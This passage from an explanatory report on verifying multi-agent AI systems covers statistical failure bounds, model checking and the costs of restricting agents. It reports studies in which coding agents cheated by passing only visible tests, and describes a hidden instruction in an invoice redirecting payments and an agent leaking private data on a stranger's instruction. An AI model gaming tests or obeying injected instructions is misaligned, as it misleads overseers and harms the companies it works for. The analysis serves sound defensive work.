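Testing can still give a numerical guarantee, though a weaker one than a proof. Run the real system n times and count the failures. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/10,000, this falls to 5% when

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 29,956

If about 30,000 runs produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the rate were that high or higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. If one run fails, we need about 47,400 runs in total to support the same bound.

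The required number of runs doesn't depend on the number of agents, their local states or the treewidth of their graph, although a run with 100 agents costs more than a run with three. The test also includes the real language models, tools and hidden links, so none of the gaps between a verified model and a deployed system arise. Recognising a failure still requires a correct specification.

But the guarantee is modest. A company that processes 1,000 invoices a day at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 makes a bad payment every ten days on average. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million would take about three million clean runs.

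Small experiments give much weaker bounds. In Vaid's study, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. If those cases were independent, the upper bound on its cheating rate under these conditions would be 3.5%. But most experiments used 14 problems with six attempts at each. If all six attempts at a problem always had the same outcome, there would be only 14 independent cases, and the bound would be 19%.

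Agents in the same network can copy each other, so they aren't independent samples either. The independent unit is a whole run of the network. On the second problem in the network experiment, all 3,055 agents followed the rule (counting each agent once per round). Treating them as independent would put the cheating rate below 1 in 1,000, but even 12 runs in which every agent followed the rule would show only that fewer than 22% of runs contain any cheating.

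The test runs must also match the conditions of use, and small differences can matter. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Four of 68 agents cheated when they worked in teams with an empty record and without that sentence. A company that tests its agents with one set of instructions and deploys them with another may therefore measure a cheating rate that differs from the rate in use.

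### Failures that sampling misses

The six-move violation can happen only if a correction arrives while a worker is waiting for approval. Suppose suppliers amend one invoice in 1,000, and 1% of those corrections arrive during that wait. If the worker always pays when this happens, the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and there is a 74% chance that 30,000 ordinary runs will not produce the violation. A model checker finds it after six moves, because its search doesn't depend on how rarely those moves occur together.

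A tester who knows about the danger can send a correction at the wrong moment in every run, then adjust the results for how rarely that happens in practice. Counterexamples from a model checker show which rare situations to create. Sampling alone doesn't show this, and it can't rule out failures that need a long run, like the one in the 40-agent counter.

Attackers cause a different problem because they choose their inputs. Suppose a certain hidden instruction in an invoice makes the worker pay the wrong account every time. If no invoice in the sample contains that instruction, 30,000 runs can all be clean, yet an attacker who finds it can make the worker fail on every invoice they send. Unlike a proof based on free choice, the bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample.

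### What restrictions cost

Limiting agents' contacts, their memory and the communication graph can make a proof feasible. Hyland and colleagues argue for designing agents with these limits from the start. Their main example is a system that can read private data, receives text from strangers and can send messages outside the company. A single agent with all three abilities could follow a stranger's instruction to leak the data. Giving each ability to a separate agent forces the data to cross an interface where software can inspect or block it. They acknowledge that local guarantees don't automatically add up to a safe system, and they don't test their argument in experiments.

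There is evidence that restrictions can make agents less effective. Reid and colleagues found that companies often allow only one agent to be active at a time in customer-facing services, which makes agents less flexible at solving problems. In the customer-transactions study, agents seldom completed a task both safely and correctly when a monitor blocked unsafe actions. The sepsis team suggests that restrictions can also make a system less safe. Its coding agents had narrow tasks and couldn't message each other, and the complete program often went untested. Adding a group chat helped the more capable models somewhat, but not reliably.

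Other results are more encouraging. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which steers a language model towards a permitted action while it is writing, instead of only blocking a forbidden one. On retail and airline tasks, where the rules are fairly clear, Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion score from 66.1% to 70.6%. When Yu and colleagues ran experiments without an attacker, the chain was as accurate as the complete graph on facts and 1.8 percentage points less accurate on maths. But each agent could answer those questions alone, so they are a weak test of how much teamwork a sparse network prevents.

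A company may not have to restrict the whole system. If every payment goes through a tool that checks the approved version, and no worker can edit the approval records, the workers can discuss suppliers freely in a group chat.

This approach works when the harm is a specific action that software can recognise and refuse. It wouldn't have protected the sepsis patients, because they were harmed by a program that missed too many cases, and the coders could write that program using only permitted actions. To find out how many cases the finished program misses, the company has to test it on patient records the agents haven't seen.
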